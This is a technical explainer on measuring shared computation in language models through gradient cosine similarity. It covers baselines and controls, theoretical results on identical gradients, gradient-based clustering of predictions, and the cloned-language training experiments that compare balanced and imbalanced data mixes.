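Small models often tie their embeddings. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters do so, and those with 8 billion or more don't. Embeddings also make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. In the Pythia models, which are untied, the embedding and unembedding matrices contain 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

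Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, can also distort the cosine. A bias acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so its gradient depends only on the backward signal. Yeh and colleagues found that, in a small text classifier, the gradients of the 102 biases added up to more over training than those of the 21,120 other parameters outside the embedding. They left biases out of their later calculations.

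To save computation, some researchers compare gradients for only one component of the network. *GradSim* uses the final classification layer. Yeh and colleagues recommended the word embedding for tracing the influence of training data, but Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that attention layers in the middle of the network were better at detecting harmful training examples. The embedding would also be useless for comparing languages that share no vocabulary.

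### 5. Take the cosines

Dividing the inner product by the gradients' lengths, which gives the cosine, makes a large difference in practice. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million training texts, their search was rated 0.003 with inner products and 0.252 with cosines, because inner products often favoured long, irrelevant texts.

A single figure for the whole network can be either a pooled cosine or a macro average. The pooled cosine treats all parameters as one long list. The macro average, which Schäfer and colleagues report, is the mean of separate cosines for the components. The pooled cosine gives more weight to components with longer gradients. If both inputs have gradients of length n₁ in one layer and n₂ in another, and the layers' cosines are c₁ and c₂, then

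pooled cosine = (n₁²c₁ + n₂²c₂) / (n₁² + n₂²)

Suppose the cosines are 0.9 and 0.1 and the lengths are equal. The pooled cosine is 0.5. Suppose also that between the layers there is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying all the first layer's weights by 3 triples the output of the ReLU, and dividing all the second layer's weights by 3 cancels this out. The network still computes exactly the same function. But a weight that is three times as large needs three times as large a change to have the same effect, so the first layer's gradients shrink to a third of their length and the second layer's triple. The pooled cosine becomes

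(0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9) / (1/9 + 9) ≈ 0.11

Dividing the first layer by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 gives a pooled cosine of 0.89. The same function on the same inputs can therefore give 0.11, 0.5 or 0.89.

Transformers also have this property. Standard attention multiplies queries by keys, which are computed with separate matrices, so tripling one matrix and dividing the other by 3 doesn't change the output. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describe a similar problem in comparing the weights of two networks, where both rescaling and reordering the neurons change the cosine. Reordering doesn't affect the cosine between two gradients from one network, because it reorders the entries of both gradients in the same way.

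The dependence on scale is appropriate for predicting the effect of plain gradient descent, whose steps also depend on scale. But it is a problem for conclusions about how the network works, because the network works the same way in all three versions.

Rescaling whole layers does not change a macro average. It multiplies both inputs' gradients for a layer by the same number, which leaves the layer's cosine unchanged, so the macro average in the example remains 0.5. But the macro average would also be 0.5 if both layers had a cosine of 0.5, so it doesn't show where in the network the gradients are similar. It also gives a component with a few hundred parameters as much weight as one with millions, and it depends on how the researcher divides the network into components.

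Rescaling a single neuron still changes the macro average. Suppose the first layer has two neurons whose incoming weights have gradients of equal length, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, so that the layer's cosine is 0.5. Tripling the second neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the function the same, but the layer's cosine becomes (0.9 + 0.1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.82. The next layer's cosine can change too. Dividing each gradient entry by its typical size, as in step 3, removes the dependence on scale if one estimates the typical sizes after the rescaling, because an entry and its typical size change by the same factor. But parameters with little effect on the loss then count about as much as important ones.

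Vitel and Chhabra warn that when scores are averaged over layers, scores with opposite signs can cancel and large scores can dominate the result. They instead ranked the training examples within each layer and added up the ranks, which often worked better than averaging. A study of translations could similarly count the layers in which a sentence's gradient is closer to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences.

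### 6. Average over pairs

One pair of sentences can have an unusual cosine by chance, so researchers average over many. If the cosines vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.009. Reporting the spread is also useful, because an average of 0.3 could come from half the pairs having a cosine of 0.6 and the other half 0, in which case the network may be sharing computation for some kinds of content and not for others. Averaging over more pairs can't show whether a network trained from a different random start would give the same result.

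### 7. Compare with baseline pairs

A cosine similarity of 0.3 between the gradients of a sentence and its translation means little on its own, because unrelated sentences can also have similar gradients. Four comparisons help to interpret it.

*Unrelated sentences in different languages* show how similar gradients are without shared content. They need little extra computation because they reuse the gradients from step 3 in new pairs. Researchers already make this kind of comparison with activations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses 2,000 translated sentences and compares each Finnish one with 50 random English ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracts the average similarity of non-parallel sentences from that of parallel ones and finds the largest difference in the middle layers.

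Comparing unrelated sentences in the same language shows how much gradient similarity comes from the language alone. *Automated Gradient-Driven Parameter Sharing for Low-Resource Multilingual Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) uses this baseline to decide how many parameters languages share. It subtracts the average gradient cosine between samples in different languages from the average between samples in the same language. If the difference is below 0.05, the languages share 75% of the parameters in the layers concerned, and if it is 0.15 or more, they share 25%.

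*Paraphrases* show how similar gradients are when both the content and the language stay the same. The gradients of translations are unlikely to be much more similar than that. Wu and colleagues made paraphrases for their comparison of activations by translating French sentences back into English. Blum and colleagues also use similarity within a language as the reference point in their score for comparing languages.

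Measuring an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much similarity exists before learning. This baseline is especially important for studies that divide one similarity by another. Blum and colleagues report that their score is typically about 1.0 at random initialisation, because an untrained network doesn't yet treat the languages differently. A high ratio alone is therefore not evidence that training has unified the network's treatment of the languages.

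The following invented figures show how the baselines can change the interpretation of the same result:

| Gradient cosine | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated sentences, different languages | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, same language | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrases | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Translations, before training | 0.02 | 0.27 |

In network A, the gradients for a sentence and its translation are almost as similar as those for two paraphrases. Most of this similarity comes from their shared content and arose during training. In network B, the gradients for a sentence and its translation are barely more similar than those for unrelated sentences in different languages, and less similar than those for two unrelated sentences in the same language.

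## When similar gradients are evidence of shared computation

For some networks, one can prove that two inputs with identical gradients went through the same computation. Charpiat and colleagues did this while studying which satellite images a network treats as similar. They use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The smallest parameter change that raises the output for input A by a small amount changes the output for input B by that amount times the inner product of the two gradients, divided by the squared length of A's gradient.

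In the toy network with three weights, the output gradients (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) have an inner product of 4, and each has a squared length of 8. A small step along the English output's gradient that raises that output from 4 to 4.1 therefore raises the Spanish output half as much, from 4 to 4.05. If the two gradients were identical, any small change to the weights would move both outputs by the same amount.

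### What identical gradients prove

Theorem 1 concerns the output. Suppose a network has a single output *f*, and its last layer computes *f* as a weighted sum of activations plus a bias:

f = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Raising w₁ by a tiny amount ε raises *f* by εa₁, so the gradient entry for w₁ is a₁. Two inputs with equal gradients therefore have equal activations in the last layer. Both inputs use the same weights, so their outputs are equal too.

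A cosine of 1 is enough for this result. It means that one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. Raising the bias by ε raises the output by ε for every input, so the bias entry is 1 in both gradients. The multiple must therefore be 1, and the two gradients are equal.

Theorem 2 extends the result to activations inside the network. If a neuron's backward signal is *d*, the gradient entry for its bias is *d*, and the entry for each of its weights is *d* times the activation that the weight multiplies. Dividing a weight's entry by the bias's entry recovers the activation. For example, if the weight's entry is 6 and the bias's entry is 2, the activation is 3. Any other input with the same gradient must also produce an activation of 3 there.

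The division is impossible if the backward signal is zero. The theorem therefore covers only what Charpiat and colleagues call useful activities, which are activations that would change the output if they changed. An activation isn't useful if it is negative and a ReLU follows it, if the weight that multiplies it is zero, or if its effects on the output cancel. Leaving these out does little harm here, because the question is how the network computes its output.

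The gradient's bias entries are the backward signals, so identical gradients also mean identical backward signals. Under the theorem's conditions, the two inputs therefore share computation in the full sense, because the network computes the same useful activations for both and its weights act on those activations with the same effect.

### Where the proofs stop

Language models violate the theorems' conditions in several ways. Many have no biases in most of their layers, and without a bias the gradient determines the activations only up to a scalar factor. For example, the gradient (2, 4) can come from activations of (1, 2) with a backward signal of 2, activations of (2, 4) with a backward signal of 1, or activations of (−1, −2) with a backward signal of −2.

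The theorems also require the gradients to be identical, or at least to have a cosine of exactly 1. For lower cosines, Charpiat and colleagues derive a limit on the difference between the two outputs that is proportional to √(1 − cosine). The limit is 10% of its value at a cosine of 0 when the cosine is 0.99, 32% when it is 0.9, and 71% when it is 0.5. The limit also depends on a constant that varies between networks, and it applies to the outputs but not to internal activations. The average cosines of 0.07 and 0.53 that Schäfer and colleagues found between cloned sentences are far too low for such a limit to be informative.

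There is some experimental evidence that cosines between 0 and 1 are meaningful, though it comes from plain networks on a simple task. Charpiat and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave and estimated how many neighbours each input had by adding up its cosines with all 2,048 inputs. Fitting more waves into the same interval meant that a network had to distinguish its inputs more finely. The number of neighbours fell in proportion to the frequency of the wave, as one would expect if the cosine measured how similarly the network treats two inputs.

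Charpiat and colleagues avoid using the loss gradient partly because the labels for their satellite images were inaccurate, with building outlines several pixels out of place. Suppose two identical images have the labels 3 and 5. A network that minimises the squared error will predict 4 for both, which is 1 too high for the first and 1 too low for the second. The two loss gradients then have a cosine of −1, although the network did the same computation on both images. Near the end of training, most of the remaining error is noise of this kind, and the loss gradient with respect to the output points in random directions.

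Text has similar noise because the same words can continue differently. "The weather today is" continues with "sunny" in one document and "rainy" in another. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.5, the loss gradients with respect to the logits for "sunny" and "rainy" are (−0.5, 0.5) in the first document and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. The parameter gradients for these two identical inputs therefore have a cosine of −1.

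Avoiding the loss is harder in a language model because the model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, comparing every pair of outputs for two inputs would take 2.5 billion inner products. For tasks with many possible answers, Charpiat and colleagues suggest comparing the right answer with one wrong answer. For "Alice Brown was born in", a researcher could differentiate the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Berlin". If the model's vocabulary is "Berlin", "Paris" and "Rome", the backward signal starts as (−1, 1, 0), however confident the model is. Using the same two cities for the Spanish sentence gives the same starting signal, so any difference between the gradients arises inside the network.

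A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. Equal gradients therefore guarantee only that the activations agree on average, with each position weighted by its effect on the output, as Charpiat and colleagues point out for image networks that reuse weights in a similar way.

Suppose two sentences have two tokens each, and the backward signal is 1 at every token. The activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2) in sentence A, and (1, 1) and (1, 1) in sentence B. Both sentences have the gradient (2, 2), so the cosine between their gradients is 1. But the cosine between the activations of any token in A and any token in B is only 0.71.

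The problem disappears for the feedforward weights of the last layer if the researcher uses only the loss on the answer token. No attention follows these weights, so the other tokens cannot influence the answer from there, and their backward signals are zero. The gradient then has a single term, so a cosine near 1 does mean that both the activations and the backward signals match, apart from their signs.

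### Grouping a model's predictions by their gradients

There is no proof for transformers, so the argument for gradient similarity rests on whether it identifies predictions that seem to need the same skill. Michaud, Liu and colleagues use it to find such predictions in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They conjecture that much of what a model learns consists of separate units, such as a fact or a simple rule, which they call quanta. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's weights may be non-zero and similar for both, while the gradients for irrelevant weights should be close to zero. They therefore use gradient similarity as what they describe as a crude proxy for "mechanistic similarity".

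Their method works as follows:

1. They took the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and chose tokens from a test corpus on which its loss was below 0.1. This means that the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 0.90. They reasoned that a model has no mechanism to find for tokens that it can't predict.
2. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. A token counted as copyable if it completed a sequence of three tokens that had already occurred. Such tokens are common, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them.
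3. For each of the 10,000 remaining tokens, they computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the attention and feedforward weights. They excluded the embeddings and the output matrix, which may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.
4. They computed the cosine for every pair of tokens, about 50 million in all, and converted each angle to a similarity between 0 and 1. An angle of 0° becomes 1, 90° becomes 0.5 and 180° becomes 0.
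5. They divided the tokens into 400 groups by spectral clustering. This method treats the tokens as points with links between them, where the strength of each link is the similarity of the two tokens, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the outside.

Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, one group contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "One day". A third seemed to involve choosing a noun that the story had already mentioned.

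In most of the groups from the Pythia model, all the predictions had the same correct token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these groups and concluded that the tokens usually belonged together for a coherent reason as well. However, two predictions with the same correct token would have somewhat similar gradients even if the model computed them differently, because the backward signal in every layer derives from the error in predicting that token. Leaving out the output matrix's own gradient doesn't remove this effect. It could also raise the cosine similarity in bilingual experiments where the answer is "Berlin" in both languages.

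### One mechanism or several

Clustering puts every token into exactly one group, so it assumes the model uses one mechanism per token. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. They found that as models get larger, the loss on most tokens improves at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

A low cosine between two gradients can be a sign of partly shared computation. Suppose predicting each of two tokens takes four mechanisms, one of which they share, and all the mechanisms' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. The two tokens' gradients then have a cosine of 0.25. But a cosine of 0.25 could also mean that every part of the computation is slightly similar, and you can't tell which from the cosine alone.

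Michaud and colleagues also tested their method on an artificial task with known parts. Each input was a string of bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to decide whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. Examples of the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than examples of different ones. But the subtask frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4, while the sizes of the groups the method found gave about −1.1. So the method is imperfect even when each example has exactly one subtask. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also notes that the groups often don't correspond to skills that a person can interpret.

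Later studies no longer assume one mechanism per token. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add two three-digit numbers and looked for examples whose losses fell at the same time. Clustering the examples by their loss curves grouped them by the position of the digit the model was predicting. The researchers then used each example's gradient to divide its changes in loss among several directions in parameter space, and clustered the examples separately for each direction. These clusters also reflected the skill of carrying a digit. Because each direction has its own clusters, one example can belong to several groups.

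Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026) trained a three-layer transformer to write numerals as English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each prediction, they tracked the inner product of its gradient with the average training gradient in a given layer through training. By the formula for a small training step, this measures how much training was improving the prediction at that moment. They broke these histories down into 13 candidate units, where each unit could contribute to many predictions and a prediction could use several units.

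Minniti and colleagues then built a sparser model from the units, with 36% of the transformer's parameters. It chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7% of cases. They haven't tested the approach on natural language. They note that it is still unknown whether the units would be stable across training runs, or whether intervening on the sparser model would reveal the transformer's own mechanisms.

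### What the groups have in common

A cluster of similar gradients could reflect a shared skill, but also a shared format, style or subject. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, examined this in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. The fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added weights. Rosser rescaled the gradients so that a few directions wouldn't dominate, then expressed each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 basic directions, or atoms.

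Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine, before rescaling, between the gradients of the 20 documents that used the atom most. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). The atoms grouped documents by type of task rather than subject, so a question about history could be close to one about science.

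This complicates studies of facts in several languages. If different factual questions can have an average cosine above 0.7, a cosine of 0.7 between a question and its translation doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact in the same way for both. Rosser's figure comes from 20 documents selected for their similarity, and from added weights only, so it isn't typical of factual questions in general. But it does mean that these studies need unrelated questions of the same type as a baseline.

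Rosser also tested whether changing the model's weights in the direction of an atom changed its behaviour accordingly. Moving along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers containing such lists from 33% to 94%, and moving in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. These directions therefore influence what the model does, but coherence was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The atom for yes-or-no questions had a much higher coherence than the one for bulleted lists (0.647 against 0.103), but it raised its behaviour by only 12 percentage points, although it could also suppress the behaviour completely.

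Style alone may be enough to separate gradients. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) collected solutions to maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed the gradient of each solution in a third, smaller model and clustered the gradients. The clusters identified which model had written each solution with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones) of 98.7%. They take this as evidence that gradients capture different ways of reasoning. But the two models may also differ in wording and layout, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from those of reasoning. Wording may also separate the gradients of translations, since two languages differ in wording far more than two models that both write in English.

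Checking the clusters against the model's behaviour is more convincing. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cluster examples by the estimated importance of each connection between the model's components. For each cluster, they take the 5% of connections that matter most as a circuit, disable the rest, and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains.

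They applied this to variants of four simple tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with two or three names in the sentence. In 7 of 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked for the other. The clustering largely separated the two variants in all seven. When they tested the clusters' circuits, four of the seven pairs also showed a clear division and one showed a weaker division. Random groups of examples showed a division in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit worked for both variants, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues used a signal other than the gradient of the weights, but their result suggests that clustering detects large differences in mechanism more reliably than small ones.

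Similar gradients may also cause shared computation. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that gradients common to many examples lead a language model to solutions that generalise across those examples. If two inputs push the same weights in the same direction, training on both reinforces those changes. On this account, two inputs' gradients could have high cosine similarity early in training, before a shared mechanism exists.

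### High cosines without shared content

A high cosine can result from something that all inputs have in common. Suppose the activations entering a weight matrix are (3, 1, 0) for an English word and (3, 0, 1) for a Spanish word, and the backward signals are equal. The inner product of the activations is 9 and each has length √10, so the gradient cosine is 0.9. Without the 3, the activations would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine would be 0. If every word in both languages has a 3 in that position, the cosine of 0.9 is not evidence of anything specific to these two words.

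The gradients themselves can have such an offset. Charpiat and colleagues trained their image network in three rounds, and each of the 20 image patches they examined was closer to all the other patches after the second round than after the first or third. They suspect that training had not fully converged by the end of the second round, so the average gradient was not zero and all the similarities shifted by the same amount.

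Unrelated pairs reveal an offset because it raises their cosines too. Another remedy is to subtract the average gradient, taken over many other inputs, before computing the cosine. Subtracting the average of only the two gradients being compared would always leave two opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1.

**Frequent tokens.** Inputs often share punctuation, digits or names, which can make their gradients similar even when the inputs are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated sentences have eight tokens each, including a comma and a full stop, and each token contributes a gradient of length 1. The comma and the full stop contribute the same gradients in both sentences, and all other pairs of contributions are at right angles. The inner product is 2 and the squared length of each gradient is 8, so the cosine is 0.25. If the model predicts the punctuation badly, so that those two tokens contribute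 gradients of length 2, the inner product is 8, the squared length is 14 and the cosine rises to 0.57.

This can happen with translations and with the synthetic languages of Blum and colleagues. One control is to compare "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" with "Alice Brown murió en Berlin" ("Alice Brown died in Berlin"). These sentences share a name and a city, as a true translation pair would, but state different facts.

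Two grammatical constructions may have similar gradients simply because they tend to occur with the same words or in similar contexts. To reduce this effect, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, used pairs of minimally different sentences, such as "John did not see anything" and the ungrammatical "John did see anything". Subtracting the gradient of the wrong sentence from the gradient of the right one should cancel most of what the two have in common. Weber and colleagues then kept only the parameters for which the difference was larger than 0.001, which on average were 5% of all parameters but accounted for 81% of the total size of the gradients.

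Weber and colleagues tested the method on 67 English constructions in three models with 27 million to 203 million parameters. They trained a copy of each model on one construction and measured the change in its accuracy on the others. The cosines between the subtracted gradients correlated at about 0.7 with these changes. In the largest model, the overlap between the sets of selected parameters correlated at only 0.39 with them, so knowing whether the gradients for two constructions point in the same direction was more informative than knowing that the constructions use the same parameters. The cosines correlated at only 0.18 with the amount of vocabulary two constructions shared.

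The same subtraction works for facts. Subtracting the loss gradient for "Paris" from the one for "Berlin" after "Alice Brown was born in" gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Charpiat and colleagues suggest this comparison of a right and a wrong answer, so the subtraction removes much of the common context and also avoids the problem of random errors.

### Low cosines despite shared weights

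The cosine can also be low when the network uses the same weights to produce the same output. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 0), and its inputs are (1, 1) for an English word and (1, −1) for a Spanish word. Its output is 2 for both words, and only the first weight contributes to it. If the backward signals are equal, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs, which is 0. The second input doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0, but the gradient still has an entry for that weight, which measures the effect of changing it. The gradient therefore depends on activations that the network computes but doesn't use. Theorem 2 still holds, because it assumes equal gradients and these two differ.

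A strong signal for the language can have a similar effect. Suppose a word's activations are (3, 0, 1) in English and (0, 3, 1) in Spanish, where the last number represents the content. Their cosine is only 0.1. If most words have a 0 in the last position, the average activations are close to (3, 0, 0) for English and (0, 3, 0) for Spanish. Subtracting each language's average leaves about (0, 0, 1) for both words, with a cosine near 1. The original 0.1 is misleading if the question is whether the network represents the content in the same way, but not if the question is how training on one word affects the other, because a training step on the English word would mostly change weights that the Spanish word doesn't use.

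Tokens that the model already predicts well cause another problem. Their gradients are short, so small differences between two predictions can change the gradients' direction a lot. Suppose the correct token is "Berlin", and the model gives "Berlin", "Paris" and "Rome" probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 in English, and 0.99, 0.001 and 0.009 in Spanish. The backward signals are (−0.01, 0.009, 0.001) and (−0.01, 0.001, 0.009), and their cosine is 0.65. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.254 and 0.246 in English, and 0.5, 0.246 and 0.254 in Spanish, those of "Paris" and "Rome" also differ by 0.008 between the languages, but the cosine is above 0.999.

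An average of cosines gives a pair of confident predictions the same weight as a pair with gradients a hundred times longer. Taking the gradient of the difference between two scores, instead of the loss, helps because it makes the backward signal at the output independent of the probabilities. Taking the gradient of the log-odds doesn't help, because it gives the same cosine as the loss.

The two main arguments for the method conflict over whether to use inputs with low loss. Michaud and colleagues chose tokens with a loss below 0.1 because the model must have some mechanism for predicting them. Charpiat and colleagues object to loss gradients near convergence, when the remaining error is mostly noise. Many of the token groups that Michaud and colleagues found were coherent, which suggests that the gradients of confident predictions do contain useful information. But for a study that compares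 individual pairs, it would be safer to choose inputs that the model predicts well and differentiate its scores instead of its loss.

### Conditions and controls

The table lists conditions for treating the cosine as evidence about shared computation, each with a control that tests it.

| Condition | Control |
|---|---|
| The similarity is specific to the common content | Compare with unrelated pairs from the same corpus, or subtract the average gradient of many other inputs |
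| It doesn't come from names, digits or punctuation | Compare with pairs that have these tokens in common but state different facts |
| It doesn't come from the answer or the type of task | Compare with other questions of the same type, and with different questions that have the same answer |
| Individual tokens match, and not only their sums | Differentiate for one answer token, and compute the activation and backward-signal cosines separately |
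| The model's errors don't determine the result | Differentiate the difference between two answers' scores instead of the loss |
| The gradients are long enough to have a stable direction | Report their lengths, and analyse confident predictions separately |
| A low cosine isn't due to a general difference between the languages | Subtract each language's average gradient and compute the cosine again |
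| The weights with similar gradients matter for both inputs | Change or disable those weights and check both outputs |

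## The experiment with cloned languages, and its repetition with English and French

A low gradient cosine between translations is hard to interpret because the translations differ in wording. Cloned languages avoid these differences. Schäfer and colleagues used them to study how the proportions of two languages in the training data affect what a model shares between them, and then repeated the experiment with English and French.

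### Earlier uses of cloned languages

The method comes from research on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Its multilingual version, which learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages, could apply skills learned in one language to another. Some researchers thought this was because the languages share pieces of words, such as numbers and links, which pull the other words into a common space. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) tested the idea with "Fake-English", English Wikipedia text with a large constant added to the Unicode number of every character. Fake-English has the same grammar and statistics as English but no characters in common with any other Wikipedia text. Bilingual models generalised across languages almost as well without the overlap.

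A tokeniser may split English and Fake-English differently, which makes the copy inexact. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoids this by adding the vocabulary size, 2,048, to each token number after tokenisation, so token 17 becomes token 2,065. It used a small corpus of 17,000 sentences, each with an exact counterpart in the other language.

Schäfer and colleagues also duplicate the vocabulary, but they assign each training sequence at random to one of the two clones, EN₁ or EN₂, so each passage appears in only one of them. In most of the experiments, the clones also share no tokens. The network can therefore learn that "cat" in EN₁ corresponds to "cat" in EN₂ only from how the tokens are used, which is the same in both clones.

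### Training and token efficiency

The main model is a transformer in the style of GPT-2 with 12 layers, 768 activations per token in each layer and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The English vocabulary has 16,000 tokens, so a model with two clones has 32,000. Each model trained with Adam for 18,265 steps, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 1.2 billion tokens in total. The training text came from books, and the tests used about 11 million tokens from other books.

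Schäfer and colleagues report performance as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 25 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity alone doesn't show whether one language helped the other, because a model also improves with more text in the same language. The researchers trained monolingual models on different amounts of text and fitted a power law to predict perplexity from the number of tokens. From this curve they calculated token efficiency (TEff), the number of tokens a monolingual model would need to match the multilingual model's perplexity in a language, divided by the number of tokens the multilingual model saw in that language. A value above 1 means that the other language helped, and a value below 1 means that it made performance worse.

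### Balanced and imbalanced clones

Since the clones are the same language in different symbols, a network that processed them in the same way could use all 1.2 billion tokens to learn both. A monolingual model trained on that much text had a perplexity of 21.9. The model trained on equal amounts of EN₁ and EN₂ had a perplexity of 26.1 in each. This was worse than the 25.3 of a monolingual model trained on half the text, so training two separate models for half as long would have given better results. The TEff was 0.89.

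A model trained on 90% EN₁ text and 10% EN₂ text had a perplexity of 32.8 in EN₂, compared with 48.4 for a monolingual model trained on the same 120 million tokens of EN₂. The TEff for EN₂ was 2.08, so the EN₁ text helped as much as about 130 million more tokens of EN₂ would have. The TEff for EN₁ was 1.00, so the EN₂ text made no difference to performance in EN₁.

The macro average of the gradient cosines between Europarl sequences in the two clones was 0.07 for the balanced model and 0.53 for the imbalanced one. If the two gradients have the same length, then in the balanced model a small training step on an EN₁ sequence would lower the loss on its clone by 7% as much as it lowers the loss on the sequence itself, and in the imbalanced model by 53% as much. These percentages are rough because the macro average is not the cosine over all parameters.

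The disjoint input embeddings cannot explain why the balanced figure is so low. Their cosine is exactly 0, but a macro average counts them as one component among many. If there were 48 other components with an average of 0.53, including the embeddings would lower the average only to 0.52.

The embeddings of matching tokens also became more similar with imbalance. Their average cosine was 0.02 in the balanced model, hardly more than for random pairs. The main text gives 0.28 for the 90/10 split, but an appendix gives the same figure for a 95/5 split. If the appendix is right, the 90/10 figure would be lower than 0.28, but similarity would still rise with imbalance. Matching embeddings were more similar for frequent tokens than for rare ones.

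To test whether skills transferred between the languages, Schäfer and colleagues trained the models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in EN₁ only, and then tested them in EN₂. Models whose original training was more imbalanced also did significantly better here.

### Is it the imbalance or the scarcity?

A language with little text of its own has more to gain from any help, so the high TEff of the rarer clone could be due to scarcity. One way to separate the two is to keep the totals equal and change the mix during training. The researchers trained a model with 90% EN₁ in the first half of training and 90% EN₂ in the second. Perplexity was 26.5 in EN₁ and 24.4 in EN₂, compared with 26.1 for both under a constant 50/50 mix. With two or three times as much training text, the schedule was better for both clones:

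| Training tokens | Constant 50/50, both clones | Schedule, EN₁ | Schedule, EN₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 26.1 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 23.3 | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| 3.6 billion | 22.2 | 21.5 | 19.3 |

The schedule fails if the switch is complete. A model that saw only EN₁ in the first half and only EN₂ in the second ended with a perplexity of more than a billion in EN₁. Its perplexity in EN₂ was 31.4, worse than the 25.3 of a monolingual EN₂ model that saw the same amount of text. In principle, the model could have reused the first clone's computation for the second by learning only new embeddings and output weights. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the learning rate in the second half was too low. Another possible explanation is that sharing develops only while the model is learning both languages, since the 90/10 schedule, which never drops a clone completely, did not have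 the same problem.

The results at larger scale are stronger evidence for the effect of imbalance than TEff is. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model was better than the 50/50 model in both clones, even though it had seen only a fifth as much EN₂ text. The same happened with a larger model of around 300 million parameters. If the 50/50 model had merged the clones, it could not have fallen behind the 90/10 model. It also fell further behind monolingual models as training went on, and its TEff dropped from 0.89 to 0.73 with twice the text and to 0.64 with three times the text.

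TEff can also be high when the text is divided equally. A model trained on ten clones with 10% of the text each had a perplexity of about 35.5 in each, and a TEff of 1.69 in EN₁. One possible reason is that a model of fixed size has the capacity to learn English twice, but not ten times. This TEff was still lower than the 2.08 for a clone with the same 10% of the text alongside one dominant clone. When one of ten clones had half the text and the other nine shared the rest equally, the TEff for EN₂, one of the nine, rose to 3.56.

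### Similar hidden states and dissimilar gradients

Schäfer and colleagues also compared hidden states, which are the activations that each layer passes to the next. They gave the models 500 Europarl sequences in both clones and averaged the cosine between the hidden states of matching tokens. Some of the layers are shown here:

| Layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 model | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
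| 90/10 model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The imbalanced model has higher activation cosines in every layer. The balanced model's gradient cosine of 0.07 suggests that it shares little of its computation between the clones, but its activation cosine reaches 0.88 in layer 4, so someone who measured only activations might conclude that it shares most of it. The paper reports no cosines for the backward signals, so the following explanations are interpretations.

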